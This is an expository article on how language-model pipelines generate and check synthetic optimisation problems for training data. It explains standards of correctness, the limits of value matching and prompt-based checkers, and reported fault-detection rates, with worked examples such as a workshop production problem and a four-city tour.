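# Checking synthetic optimisation problems with language models: what prompt-based validation can and cannot guarantee

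## What makes a synthetic optimisation problem correct?

Mathematical optimisation is the study of how to find the best decision among those allowed. Power companies use it to choose which plants to run each hour, and delivery firms use it to plan routes. A program called a solver computes the answer, but someone must first write the problem in mathematical form, which takes training. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81% of surveyed users of the Gurobi solver hold advanced degrees. Since the 2022 NL4Opt competition, researchers have been trying to get large language models to do this translation.

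Training a language model for the task takes thousands of solved examples. Experts write few of them, so research groups use language models to generate more, which are called synthetic optimisation problems. The groups often use language models to check these problems too, with prompts that list what to look for. What the checking can guarantee depends on how correctness is defined. Researchers use at least four standards, and an example can meet three of them and still encode the wrong problem.

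### Optimisation models and solvers

An optimisation model consists of variables, which stand for the quantities to decide; an objective, which is the quantity to make as large or as small as possible; and constraints, which are the conditions that any acceptable decision must meet. When the objective and constraints are all sums of variables times fixed numbers, the model is a linear programme. Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, write it as

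minimise cᵀx, subject to Ax ≤ b and ℓ ≤ x ≤ u.

Here x is the list of variables and c lists the cost of one unit of each. Each row of A and the matching entry of b form one constraint, and ℓ and u give the smallest and largest values each variable may take. Maximising a profit is the same as minimising its negative.

A mixed-integer linear programme also requires some variables to be whole numbers, which can change the answer. In one NL4Opt problem, a dieter eats only bowls of salmon and eggs. The dieter needs at least 2,000 calories and 90 grams of protein, can have eggs for at most 40% of meals, and wants as little sodium as possible. If fractions of a bowl are allowed, the best diet is about 4.6 bowls of salmon and 3.1 of eggs, with 430.8 mg of sodium. This was the recorded answer until *Step-Opt* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrected it. The dieter must eat whole bowls, so the right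 diet is five of salmon and three of eggs, with 460 mg.

A decision that meets every constraint is feasible. A model with no feasible decision is infeasible, and a model whose objective can improve without end is unbounded. A solver such as Gurobi, COPT or HiGHS reports either of these conditions, and otherwise returns an optimal solution and its value. It works only from the model it receives, which may differ from the intended problem. In an example from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) about choosing which sites to open, the faithful model has an optimum of 590. Omitting the fixed costs of opening sites gives 315, and omitting the capacity limits gives 565. The solver can report all three as optimal, and *SLAI T-Rex* concludes that this status certifies only the optimum of the program somebody actually built.

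### The workshop problem

An item of training data might describe a workshop that makes tables and chairs. The workshop earns $30 on each table and $20 on each chair. It can store 100 items and has 150 hours of labour. A table takes two hours to make and a chair takes one. The workshop can sell at most 60 tables and must deliver at least 20 of them to a customer. How many tables and chairs should it make to earn the most?

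That paragraph is the problem description. With t tables and c chairs, the optimisation model is:

- maximise 30t + 20c
- storage: t + c ≤ 100
- labour: 2t + c ≤ 150
- sales limit: t ≤ 60
- customer's order: t ≥ 20
- c ≥ 0, with t and c whole numbers

The best plan is 50 tables and 50 chairs, which earns a profit of $2,500. Multiplying the storage and labour constraints by 10 and adding them gives 30t + 20c ≤ 1,000 + 1,500. The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than $2,500.

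The remaining part of the item is solver code, a short program that declares the variables, objective and constraints in a solver's own commands. Wu and colleagues define each item in *Step-Opt* similarly, as a description that states an objective, constraints and all the numbers, paired with a mathematical model and a program that implement it.

The parts of a problem can be inconsistent. The sample item printed in *Step-Opt* concerns a company that splits vehicles between two operations, at $400 and $300 each, and the task is to find the minimum total cost. The program minimises the cost, but the written model above it is headed "Maximize". Solved as printed, the written model gives $100,000 instead of the correct $12,000. Running the program would not reveal the error, because the solver reads only the program, but a language model trained on the item learns from the written model as well.

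In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of agreement with exact logical queries. They had language models of six sizes write a model and a program for each of 3,034 problems. Of the 4,931 outputs with a correct final answer, 4,588 also had a proven match between the written model and the program. The other 343 include pairs that the method could not decide, so they are not all mismatches. Zhang and colleagues point out that even when a model and program provably match, both can omit the same requirement of the problem description.

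### Four standards of correctness

The least demanding standard is that the code runs. A program fails this standard if it crashes or contains an undefined variable or a misspelt solver command, and anyone who runs it will see the error at once.

The next condition is feasibility, which means that the solver finds at least one acceptable decision and a finite optimum. If the workshop owed 70 tables and could sell only 60, no plan could meet both limits. A feasibility check catches such contradictions but few of the mistakes that language models make. In a comparison of several modelling methods, *ASTOR* (2026) reports at most three infeasible or unbounded models per method on its problems with strict constraints. Wrong objective values were much more common, and about two thirds of them were better than the true optimum, which is a sign of a missing constraint. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues,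 2026) reports an extreme case. On problems built by combining several requirements, up to 91.1% of outputs gave a feasible solution, but only 0.5% were correctly formulated.

A stricter standard requires the optimal value to be right, which for the workshop means $2,500. Benchmarks, the sets of test problems on which researchers compare language models, mostly score answers this way. *Step-Opt*, for example, counts an answer as correct if it is within one part in 10,000 of the reference value. New synthetic problems have no reference value, so researchers often use value matching instead. They accept a problem when two optimisation models of it, usually written in separate attempts, give the same optimal value.

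No single number can show that a model is faithful to its description. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, observe that a word problem describes a family of problems, one for each setting of the quantities in the text. Let θ denote the list of those quantities, which in the workshop problem includes 150 hours and 60 tables. A model is faithful if, as θ varies, it allows exactly the decisions that the description allows, and if its objective matches the described one up to a positive constant factor. *ORGEval* (2025) likewise requires equivalent models to agree for every parameter value, and calls comparing solver outputs on particular instances a much weaker proxy.

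The difference matters to users because a firm usually solves the same problem repeatedly, keeping the model and changing the numbers each week. According to Xiao and colleagues, this is why industry mostly works with models whose parameters are symbols. Bu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *OR for AI That Does OR*, distinguish "solution correctness", which concerns the given instance, from "formulation correctness", which concerns every instance consistent with the description. But like much of the literature, they measure only solution correctness.

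Faithfulness also requires a description that fully specifies the problem. One entry in IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial problems, is about allocating fighter jets between combat and pilot training but gives no numerical value for any parameter. Other descriptions can be read in two ways. In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had experts judge models against their descriptions and needed a third label, "indeterminate", for cases where the text contradicted itself or left an important convention unspecified.

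### Why equal optimal values do not prove equal models

Suppose a language model leaves the 60-table sales limit out of the workshop model. The code runs, the problem is feasible, and the optimal value is still $2,500. The proof above explains why. It uses only the storage and labour constraints, so it holds for any model that contains both.

If the workshop hires more labour and has 180 hours, the faithful model gives 60 tables and 40 chairs, worth $2,600. The faulty one gives 80 tables and 20 chairs, worth $2,800, but a manager who followed it would build 20 more tables than the workshop can sell. The two models return the same value at every whole number of hours from 40 to 160 and differ only above 160.

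Two models can have equal optimal values without allowing the same plans. *RPX* (2026) proves that the optimal values of models M and N are equal if one rule turns every feasible decision of M into a feasible decision of N that is no worse, and another rule does the same from N to M. At 150 hours, the faithful and faulty workshop models satisfy this condition. The faulty model allows every plan that the faithful model allows, and in the other direction the rule can send every plan, even one with 70 tables, to 50 tables and 50 chairs. The theorem is sound and useful for replacing one model with a faster one on fixed data, but it doesn't require the two sets of feasible plans to match.

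Equally good models can also have different optimal values. Zadorojniy and colleagues give the example of a profit stated in another currency. If the workshop's model expressed profit in cents, its optimal value would be 250,000, and value matching would reject it even though its optimal plan would be the same.

How often an optimisation model with the right value is wrong depends on which language model wrote it. Reviewers working with Wu, Shen and colleagues inspected all 359 outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash that had the right value on six benchmarks, and found four unfaithful ones, or 1.1%. One of them resembles the workshop example. It omitted a requirement to use at least five large boxes, but its value was still right because the best plan used six anyway. Li and Hai found a higher rate among the outputs of a much smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their tests flagged 155 of 562 candidates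 with the right value on NL4Opt problems, and a review of every flagged candidate found real defects in about 36. That is at least 6% of the 562, since nobody reviewed the unflagged ones.

Li and Hai also planted errors in models known to be right. Of 5,545 models with one deliberate fault each, 23.8% kept the correct optimal value, as did 42% of those missing a constraint. These percentages measure how often a fault leaves the value unchanged. The reviewers' 1.1% is the share of faulty models among those with the right value. That share stays small when the writer makes few mistakes, so the figures are consistent.

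A mathematical comparison with a reference model can find such differences without looking at the optimal value. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) gave three language models 173 problems in two versions each. Among the programs that built a readable optimisation model, exact arithmetic proved that 49 of 334 from GPT-5.4, 35 of 156 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25 of 196 from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B differed from the reference in at least one respect, such as the set of feasible decisions or the way the objective ranks them. The true numbers may be higher, since the method returns "unknown" wherever it can prove neither agreement nor difference.

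### A four-city tour with the wrong answer

In the workshop the missing constraint happened to do no harm at the stated numbers. An error in MAMO ComplexLP, a benchmark of 211 harder problems, shows what happens when it does. A truck must visit four cities, each exactly once, and return to its start at the lowest total cost. The costs are the same in both directions:

| Leg | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 52 |
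| 1–3 | 89 |
| 1–4 | 11 |
| 2–3 | 14 |
| 2–4 | 13 |
| 3–4 | 87 |

The usual model has a variable for each possible leg, equal to 1 if the truck drives it and 0 if not, and constraints that the truck enters and leaves every city once. These constraints also allow two separate loops, one between cities 1 and 4 and the other between cities 2 and 3, which a single truck cannot drive. The loops cost 11 + 11 + 14 + 14 = 50, which was the published answer. A correct model adds subtour elimination constraints, which require at least one chosen leg to lead out of every smaller group of cities. With four cities there are only three different round trips. The cheapest is 1–3–2–4–1, which costs 89 + 14 + 13 + 11 = 127. Wu and colleagues substituted this answer when they checked the benchmarks for *Step-Opt*.

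The code behind the answer of 50 presumably ran without errors, and the solver's arithmetic was right. Value matching would catch the mistake only if the second model contained the missing constraints, because two models that both left them out would give 50. Researchers have since revised the benchmark, and *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) uses a corrected release with 203 of the 211 problems.

### What a guarantee would have to state

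Wu and colleagues write that the prompted checks in *Step-Opt* ensure that descriptions and solutions are "error-free". "Error-free" could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

A *sound test* is one that no faithful model can fail, so any model that fails it is faulty. For the workshop, one such test lowers the sales limit to 10 tables while the customer is still owed 20, which makes every faithful model infeasible. The model without a sales limit still returns $2,500, so it fails. A test that raises the limit from 60 to 70 and requires the profit to change is unsound, because the faithful model's profit stays at $2,500. A model that passes a sound test may still be wrong, so Li and Hai never treat a pass as proof of correctness.

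An *error bound* is a proved upper limit, at a stated confidence, on the share of a pipeline's accepted items that are wrong. For example, we might know with 95% confidence that at most 3% of the accepted items are unfaithful. The bound applies to the dataset as a whole and does not identify which items are wrong. An audit, in which experts review a random sample of accepted items, can provide such a bound.

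*Fault coverage* is the share of possible faults that a set of tests detects. Zadorojniy and colleagues estimate it with a method from software testing. They make many copies of a model, plant a small error in each, and calculate the share of copies that fail the tests. The estimate depends on which tests are used, as the table shows for the workshop. It lists the optimal values of the faithful model and four faulty ones at three amounts of labour.

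| Model | 110 hours | 150 hours | 180 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $2,000 | $2,500 | $2,600 |
| No sales limit | $2,000 | $2,500 | $2,800 |
| No customer's order | $2,100 | $2,500 | $2,600 |
| No storage limit | $2,000 | $2,800 | $3,400 |
| No labour limit | $2,600 | $2,600 | $2,600 |

Comparing values at 150 hours alone detects two of the four omissions, a fault coverage of 50%. Adding 180 hours raises coverage to 75%, and then adding 110 hours raises it to 100%. The 100% applies only to this list of faults. A model with an invented limit of 75 chairs would match the faithful one in all three columns but give the wrong optimum at 120 hours, where the best plan has 80 chairs.

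*Problem coverage* is the extent to which a dataset contains the kinds of problem its users will meet. A thousand error-free variations on the workshop problem would include no delivery routes, so training a language model on them would not teach it about subtours. Measuring problem coverage requires a description of what users will ask for, which inspecting individual items cannot provide.

A prompt-based checker is a language model told to judge a problem or its solution, one item at a time. Its verdict is not a sound test, because the checker can reject a faithful model. The verdict does not give an error bound either. That would require the checker's true acceptance rate s (the share of correct items it accepts), its false acceptance rate f (the share of wrong items it accepts), and the share of items that were wrong before the check. If every item was wrong, then everything the checker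 accepts is wrong, however small f is.

The verdict does not measure coverage either. Instructing the checker to examine every constraint does not establish which omissions it would catch, and judging one routing problem does not show whether the dataset contains enough of them. Repeating the same kind of check may not help, because a reviewer can misread a constraint just as the writer did, as Bu and colleagues observe. If both treat "at most 60 tables" as background detail, the workshop model enters the dataset without its sales limit, but with a correct answer and a favourable review.

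## How do data pipelines generate and check these problems?

Research groups generate synthetic problems in one of two directions. Some have a language model write a new problem description and then solve it, which produces an optimisation model and a program. Others start with an optimisation model and have a language model describe it in words, a step they call back-translation. In the workshop example, the first approach would start with the paragraph about tables and chairs, and the second with the list of constraints.

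The order in which a pipeline generates the problem description and the optimisation model affects what it can check. A pipeline that starts with the description has no known answer to check against, and finding one means building a model that might be wrong. Starting with the optimisation model lets a solver compute the optimum before a language model writes the description. The language model may still omit a constraint or garble a number, but the pipeline can check for such errors by having another language model rebuild the optimisation model from the description alone, then comparing the new optimum with the known one.

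### OR-Instruct

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ORLM*, introduced an early description-first pipeline called OR-Instruct. They began with 686 cases from textbooks and their own industrial projects. To generate new problems, they showed GPT-4 one of 100 business scenarios and three examples. Two examples were real, and the third was synthetic once synthetic ones were available. GPT-4 also altered the original cases by changing an objective or constraint, rewording the description, or modelling the same requirement with a different technique. Two rounds produced 32,481 items.

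The pipeline filtered items with simple rules, none of which compared a model with its description. A pattern-matching function repaired small mistakes in the solver commands, and the pipeline discarded any item whose program still did not run. In the final round, it also removed duplicates and items that overlapped with benchmarks. On average, filtering removed about 39% of the items in each round.

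Accounts differ on how much manual work these pipelines involved. Xiao and colleagues describe human experts filtering out poor items in such pipelines, and Wu and colleagues write that OR-Instruct needs a lot of manual post-processing. Huang and colleagues, who built OR-Instruct, mention only an automatic filter and manual sampling to measure quality. In their samples, about 70% of the newly written items and 75% of the altered ones were correct. They considered this acceptable because the filtering was automatic and inexpensive.

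### How Step-Opt-Instruct evolves a problem

Step-Opt-Instruct, the pipeline behind *Step-Opt*, also writes the description first, but it checks each item before later items can build on it. Wu and colleagues gave it 260 seed examples and ran it with GPT-4 Turbo. Each iteration picks a seed at random and applies one of five prompts.

Three of the prompts make a problem more complex by changing or adding a constraint, altering the objective, or adjusting the parameters. In the workshop example, a new constraint might require at least as many chairs as tables, and a parameter change might add a third product. Another prompt moves the problem to a different field, so tables and chairs might become two kinds of hospital appointment. The last prompt merges two problems into one, and these merged problems pass the checks least often.

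The prompts limit how fast problems can grow, because GPT-4 Turbo often fails on very complex problems. The constraint prompt allows "a maximum of one" change, the parameter prompt allows one new entity, and a merged problem must be about as long as one of its sources. All five prompts include an instruction to write a single new problem without solving it.

A description checker then checks the new text for missing components, such as a goal or a number. If any are missing, it returns the error, and the language model rewrites the description until it passes or the attempts run out.

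The pipeline then asks the language model for a solution, giving it the new description together with the seed's description, model and program. The language model must keep the format and structure "as consistent as possible" with the seed. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the task easier, since only the changed part needs new modelling. It also makes faults in the seed easy to copy. If the seed's model lacks a sales limit, a new model that follows it closely will probably lack one too.

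### What the solution checkers look for

Three more checkers examine the solution. The variable checker follows step-by-step instructions, with examples of common types, to decide whether the variables suit the problem. In the dieter's problem, it should detect that the number of bowls must be a whole number. The constraint checker compares the constraints with the description. The program checker runs the code and records its output or error message.

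The paper's appendix prints the constraint checker's prompt. It tells the language model to rely on "the problem description and common sense" and adds: "No assumptions or conjectures should be made." The task has four steps:

1. Find the constraints in the written model and in the code.
2. Check that they agree with the problem.
3. Check any use of the Big-M method.
4. Check that the code contains the same constraints as the written model.

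A checker that starts from the model's constraints can judge each one and still miss a requirement that the model omits. To notice that the workshop's sales limit is missing, it must also check that each requirement in the description appears in the model. Step 2 may include this check, but the appendix omits the step's details.

The Big-M method is a way to express a choice between two conditions in a linear model. Suppose that two quantities, x₁ and x₂, must differ by at least a. The model needs a variable y, which is either 0 or 1, and a very large constant M:

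x₁ − x₂ ≥ a − M·y

x₂ − x₁ ≥ a − M·(1 − y)

If y is 0, x₁ must exceed x₂ by at least a, and the large constant keeps the other condition from having any effect. If y is 1, x₂ must exceed x₁ instead.

Published answers contain mistakes of this kind. In one problem from MAMO EasyLP, a benchmark of simpler problems, a manager must allocate resources so that purchasing and logistics differ by at least 200 units. The original program required purchasing to be the larger, which gave a minimum cost of $1,000. Wu and colleagues corrected this to $800, because logistics can be the larger and costs $4 a unit, compared with $5 for purchasing.

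The constraint checker ends its output with either "There are no errors found" or the word "ERROR" followed by the fault and advice on fixing it. The pipeline passes any error to the language model that wrote the solution, with an instruction to make only the necessary corrections. It then repeats the checks on the new version, and discards the problem after a set number of failures.

The full run took 8,400 iterations and about 64,000 queries. It kept 4,464 items and discarded the other 46.86%. An average iteration used 3.14 queries on the description alone. Writing and checking a description once takes two queries, so rewriting must have been common. Rewriting can repair faults, but it also gives the checker several chances to pass a faulty item by mistake.

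Every accepted problem joined the pool of seeds. By the end of the run, more than 94% of the pool was synthetic, so most of the later problems were probably derived from other generated ones. Wu and colleagues designed the immediate checks to stop errors from spreading this way. OR-Instruct had a different safeguard. It altered only original cases and showed GPT-4 two real examples whenever it asked for a new problem.

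### Two sample items with the wrong objective

Step-Opt-Instruct's checkers might miss an error in the paper's own sample item. The item's description and program minimise the objective, but its written model says "Maximize". The checkers cover the description, variables, constraints and program, but none is specifically assigned the objective. The constraint checker compares the model with the code, but its printed instructions concern only constraints. The program checker runs only the code, which is correct.

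The error may come from the paper rather than the dataset. The figure shows a shortened program that uses a variable it never declares, so somebody evidently edited the item for print.

*ORLM* contains a similar mismatch. Its sample problem is to move 25 tons of cargo by truck, aeroplane or ship, without using both trucks and ships. The description and program give the cost of sending cargo by ship as $130 per ton, but the written model has $80. The correct plan is to send 10 tons by truck and 15 by aeroplane, for $2,800, whereas solving the written model gives a plan to send everything by ship, for $2,000. This too may be a printing error, but OR-Instruct's filters could not have caught it, because they test only whether the program runs.

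### SIRL's judge and vote

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) adapted OR-Instruct in *Solver-Informed RL* to produce problem descriptions paired with optimal values. In their reinforcement learning method, SIRL, a language model attempts each problem and earns a reward for reaching the recorded value. SIRL therefore needs the correct optimal value for each problem, but not a stored optimisation model.

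A language model first judges whether each new problem description is realistic and consistent. This check happens before any optimisation model exists, so it cannot catch modelling mistakes. The pipeline then prompts a language model in ten different roles, each time to write an optimisation model and a program. The language model repairs any program that fails and writes a new optimisation model if one is infeasible.

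Rewriting infeasible models can introduce errors when the problem description contradicts itself. If the workshop owes 70 tables but can sell only 60, for example, the language model can produce a feasible model only by dropping or changing a requirement. If the judge has missed the contradiction, the repair step makes a wrong answer more likely.

To choose an answer, Chen and colleagues compare the ten models on four features. These are the optimal value, whether the model maximises or minimises, the number of 0-or-1 variables, and the number of other whole-number variables. Each response r gets the score

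S(r) = √n₁ + √n₂ + √n₃ + √n₄,

where each n is the number of responses, including r itself, that agree with r on one feature. The pipeline records the optimal value of the highest-scoring response.

The extra features can correct the result of a simple vote. Suppose that four of ten responses to the dieter's problem allow fractions of a bowl and give 430.8 mg. The other six use whole bowls. Three of these give the right answer of 460 mg, and three make mistakes that lead to three different values. A vote on values alone would choose 430.8. All ten responses minimise and use no 0-or-1 variables, so those features add the same amount to every score. The remaining terms come to √4 + √4 = 4 for the fractional models and √3 + √6 ≈ 4.18 for the correct ones, so 460 is chosen.

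The features do not reveal a missing constraint. Suppose the workshop has 180 hours of labour and six of the ten models omit the sales limit. Those six give a profit of $2,800, while the four correct models give $2,600. All ten maximise and have the same two whole-number variables, so the pipeline records the majority's incorrect profit. Ten responses are stronger evidence than one only if they tend to contain different mistakes, and prompting one language model in different roles does not ensure that.

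A final filter removes easy problems. Chen and colleagues drop a pair if a weaker language model reaches the recorded value in at least eight of ten attempts. This saves training effort, but it can raise the share of wrong answers, because the filter removes a wrong pair only if the weaker model makes the same mistake at least eight times. If 50 of 1,000 pairs are wrong and the filter removes 400 correct ones, the share of wrong pairs rises from 5% to 8.3%.

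### OptMATH's back-translation and value matching

*OptMATH* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts with the optimisation model. Its 53 generators each fill a particular type of model with different numbers. A language model adjusts each generator's settings until enough of the resulting optimisation models are feasible, suitably complex and quick to solve. The generators produced more than 600,000 models.

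A language model then writes a description from the general formulation and the numbers. It checks whether the description matches the mathematics, includes every constraint, has the right numbers and is clear, then revises it. This self-check relies entirely on prompts, but it does not decide whether an item enters the dataset.

The pipeline uses value matching to decide whether to accept an item. AutoFormulator, a language model that Lu and colleagues trained for the purpose, reads the description and builds a new optimisation model and program. The pipeline solves both the original and the rebuilt model, and accepts the item only if their optimal values agree. The dataset stores the rebuilt model, so a fault in it becomes part of the training data.

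For example, if AutoFormulator omitted the workshop's sales limit, the pipeline would accept the unfaithful model at 150 hours of labour and add it to the dataset, but would reject it at 180.

Value matching can also reject a good item. If the description omits the sales limit, AutoFormulator can encode that description faithfully and get $2,800 at 180 hours. The description and rebuilt model agree and would make a sound training item, but the pipeline discards them because the original model gives $2,600.

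Lu and colleagues acknowledge that different problems can have equal optimal values, and they manually checked 1% of the items to support the method. They also expanded the dataset by having language models reword 50,000 items, change their numbers or add constraints. The original optimisation model no longer gives the right answer once a constraint is added, so the pipeline has a language model solve each altered description twice and compares the results. This test is weaker because both attempts can make the same mistake.

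### Other pipelines that start from a model

*OptiBench Meets ReSocratic* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReSocratic, a method in which a language model writes the starting optimisation model too. It adds the variables first, then the objective, then one constraint at a time, and each step pairs a short explanation with its mathematics. Further prompts turn the result into a program and a description. From the third step onwards, every partial version also becomes a training item, so one long model yields several problems.

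The pipeline rejects steps in the wrong format, removes close copies, and deletes any item whose program fails. It does not check whether the final description matches the model. Yang and colleagues checked 30 items by hand and found 26 correct, compared with 23 and 24 out of 30 for two description-first methods. They conclude that starting from the model gives more accurate data, but a difference of two or three items could easily be due to chance.

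Newer pipelines try to make it harder to pass value matching by accident. *SLAI T-Rex* requires the description to preserve every coefficient, limit and unit without revealing the optimal value or any code. The language model that rebuilds the optimisation model may not write the reference answer into its program or work backwards from the optimum to a missing number. If the workshop's description mentioned a profit of $2,500, a language model could adjust its constraints until it got that figure, and the match would be weak evidence that the constraints were correct.

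*Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) adds another check for delivery-route problems. Its pipeline starts from expert-written programs. For each problem, it prepares one plan that meets every constraint and several that each break exactly one. It tests the rebuilt model on these plans in addition to value matching. In the workshop example, 70 tables and 10 chairs would break only the sales limit. If the rebuilt model allowed this plan, the test would reveal that the limit was missing, even at 150 hours, when the model's optimal value is correct.

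### Which steps rely on prompts

Few pipelines rely on prompts at every stage. Language models write the descriptions in every pipeline, but even Step-Opt-Instruct runs every program. The important difference is how the pipelines check whether a model matches its description. Step-Opt-Instruct uses prompted variable and constraint checkers for this, because running the program shows only that it works. SIRL uses a prompted judge for descriptions but chooses answers by comparing solved models. OptMATH uses prompts to improve its descriptions and a solver to compare optimal values.

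Other pipelines give the prompted judge a smaller role. *OPT-Engine* (2026) computes each answer with a solver before a language model rewords the problem, then checks the new wording with both a language-model judge and fixed rules. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) starts with known answers and uses a solver to validate different modelling approaches to each problem. Its language-model judge only removes approaches that are too similar.

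Running code does not by itself make a check reliable. *COOPA* (2026) makes this point about LLMOPT, which corrects its own work up to 12 times. LLMOPT responds to execution errors and solver messages, so a wrong model that runs normally can go uncorrected through every round.

The table lists the faults that each check cannot detect even when it works as intended. Prompt-based checkers can also miss faults they are meant to detect.

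| Check | What it reads | Does it run code? | Faults it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Instruct: filters | Program, duplicate problems | Yes | Wrong models whose programs run |
| Step-Opt-Instruct: description checker | Description | No | Faults in the model or program |
| Step-Opt-Instruct: variable checker | Description and solution | No | Wrong constraints or objective |
| Step-Opt-Instruct: constraint checker | Description, model and program | No | Wrong objective, going by its printed instructions |
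| Step-Opt-Instruct: program checker | Program and its output | Yes | Wrong models whose programs run |
| SIRL: judge | Description | No | Modelling mistakes made later |
| SIRL: vote | Optimal values, directions and variable counts of ten models | Yes | Mistakes that most of the models share |
| OptMATH: self-criticism | Original model and description | No | Mistakes in the rebuilt model |
| OptMATH: value matching | Two optimal values | Yes | Faults that leave the value unchanged |
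| ReSocratic: filters | Format, similarity and program | Yes | Descriptions that do not match the model |
| *Beyond Objective Equivalence*: prepared plans | Whether the rebuilt model allows each plan | Yes | Missing constraints that none of the plans breaks |

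## How well do language models find faults in optimisation models?

A checker's detection rate is the share of wrong items it rejects (1 − f), and its false alarm rate is the share of correct items it rejects (1 − s). An experiment has to measure both, because a checker that rejected everything would detect every fault but also reject every correct item.

Measuring these rates requires items that experts have already judged. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 8,000 such items to test a checker of the same name.

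### OptArgus's specialists

Each item that OptArgus examines consists of a problem description, a written model and a program. The item is correct if the model encodes the description and the program implements the model. Li and colleagues list 83 types of fault: 18 in the objective, 18 in the variables, 31 in the constraints and 16 in the program. In a constraint fault, for example, the model might have "at most two" where the description has "exactly two". In a program fault, the program might leave out a constraint that is in the model.

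OptArgus divides the work among several prompts so that no single prompt has to look for all 83 types at once. A coordinating agent, the conductor, reads the item and decides which of four specialists to call, covering the objective, variables, constraints and program. Each specialist reports suspected faults with the evidence for them. The conductor can call another specialist to check a report, for instance when an apparent fault in the objective may come from a badly defined variable. Fixed rules then remove duplicate and weak reports, and the item passes if no reports remain.

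Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single prompt given the same list of faults and the same inputs. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main tests.

The clean test had 484 items that six experts had certified as correct. The single prompt raised a false alarm on 51.7% of them and OptArgus on 14.7%. When Li and colleagues reran OptArgus on the same items, its rate was 17.6%, so its verdicts varied somewhat between runs. With Qwen3-Max-Preview in place of DeepSeek-V3.2, the false alarm rates were 39.7% for the single prompt and 27.3% for OptArgus.

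In the next test, experts planted one fault in each of 1,266 correct items. OptArgus's top diagnosis gave the right category of fault, such as "constraint", for 76.7% of the items and the exact type for 40.3%. The single prompt scored 72.3% and 33.9%. These scores measure diagnosis rather than detection, since a checker that misidentifies a fault still rejects the item. The explanation attached to a rejection is therefore often wrong, which matters when a pipeline uses it to repair the item.

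### Detection on naturally occurring faults

Planted faults may differ from the ones language models make. Li and colleagues therefore had 13 language models attempt the same 484 problems, and experts judged all 6,292 results. They found 2,084 of them wrong. The checkers' results on these items are F1 scores, which combine detection with false alarms:

F1 = 2C / (2C + A + M)

Here C is the number of wrong items caught, A the number of false alarms and M the number of wrong items missed. Rejecting all 6,292 items would score 0.50. With DeepSeek-V3.2, OptArgus scored 0.617 and the single prompt 0.521. With Qwen3-Max-Preview, OptArgus scored 0.598 and the single prompt 0.495, slightly worse than rejecting everything.

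Detection rates can be estimated from these scores by assuming the same false-alarm rates as in the clean test. If OptArgus, using DeepSeek-V3.2, again rejected 14.7% of correct items, it raised about 619 false alarms on the 4,208 correct items here. Its score of 0.617 then implies that it caught about 1,206 wrong items, or 58%. The same calculation gives the single prompt a detection rate of about 72%. On this estimate, the specialists caught fewer faults than the single prompt but wrongly rejected far fewer correct models. With Qwen3-Max-Preview, the specialists caught more faults than the single prompt (about 66% compared with 59%) and also raised fewer false alarms.

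The faults came mostly from weaker language models. Qwen3-4b alone produced 419 of the wrong items, most of them with faulty programs. Li and colleagues excluded GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as problem solvers because they would have made too few mistakes on these problems. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to find.

### Opt-Verifier's two-sided check

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check both the structure of an optimisation model and its solution. To check the structure, one agent first reads the problem description and records the general type of problem, the particular variant and the constraints it requires. Another agent then writes the model, and an interpreter summarises the model in the same form without seeing the description. Finally, an evaluator compares the two summaries.

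In the workshop example, the summary of the description would include the sales limit of 60 tables. If the optimisation model omitted this limit, its summary would too, and the evaluator should detect the difference.

For the solution check, a solver computes the best plan and an agent explains it in words. Another agent looks for contradictions between this explanation and the original description. If the workshop model lacks the sales limit, its plan for 180 hours of labour breaks that limit, and the second agent could notice. Its plan for 150 hours breaks no rule, so the agent has no evidence of the fault.

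The structure check depends on the first summary. If the agent that reads the description leaves the sales limit out of its summary, the model built from that summary will probably omit it too, and the two summaries will match. Liu and colleagues' main test of the checkers did not cover this risk, because the evaluator received correct summaries prepared by people.

That test used 30 problems from IndustryOR, with one correct model and nine altered ones for each. The reported scores ranged from 83% to 93%. The paper calls them accuracy in one place and precision in another, but a checker that rejected every model would score 90% on either measure. Both checks scored below 90% on the hardest problems.

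Liu and colleagues also tested the checks on mistakes that language models had made themselves. Both relied on GPT-4o-mini. The detection rates were:

| Fault in | Structure check | Solution check |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 83% | 95% |
| Constraints | 67% | 79% |
| Objective | 89% | 94% |
| Parameters | Not reported | 72% |

The structure check did worst on constraint faults, missing a third of them. The solution check did worst on faults in the parameters, the numbers in the model. This may be because a wrong price or capacity can still lead to a plan that looks reasonable.

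### Gains in final accuracy

Many papers report how much a checker improves the final answers instead of how many faults it finds. On the 100 problems of IndustryOR, Opt-Verifier found the correct optimal value for 45. Removing the structure check reduced this to 29, and removing the solution check reduced it to 41. On MAMO ComplexLP, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 55.2% without the structure check and to 53.1% without the solution check.

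*TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains from checking at three stages. The first validator checks a specification, which lists the facts in the description, any ambiguities that affect the model, and how to resolve them. For the dieter's problem, the specification should state that bowls come in whole numbers. Four agents then propose written models that meet the specification, a fifth chooses one, and a second validator checks its variables, constraints and objective. The third validator compares the program with the written model and considers what happened when the program ran. Each validator can send work back up to five times. After that, the specification or written model moves to the next stage even if the validator still objects.

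Fang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and reported the best of five runs. On IndustryOR, the three validators together raised accuracy by 11.1 to 13.1 percentage points. When they studied the validators separately, the model validator contributed 4.0 to 8.1 points, the program validator 2.0 to 6.1, and the specification validator 1.0 to 4.0. The benchmark has 99 problems, so one point is about one problem.

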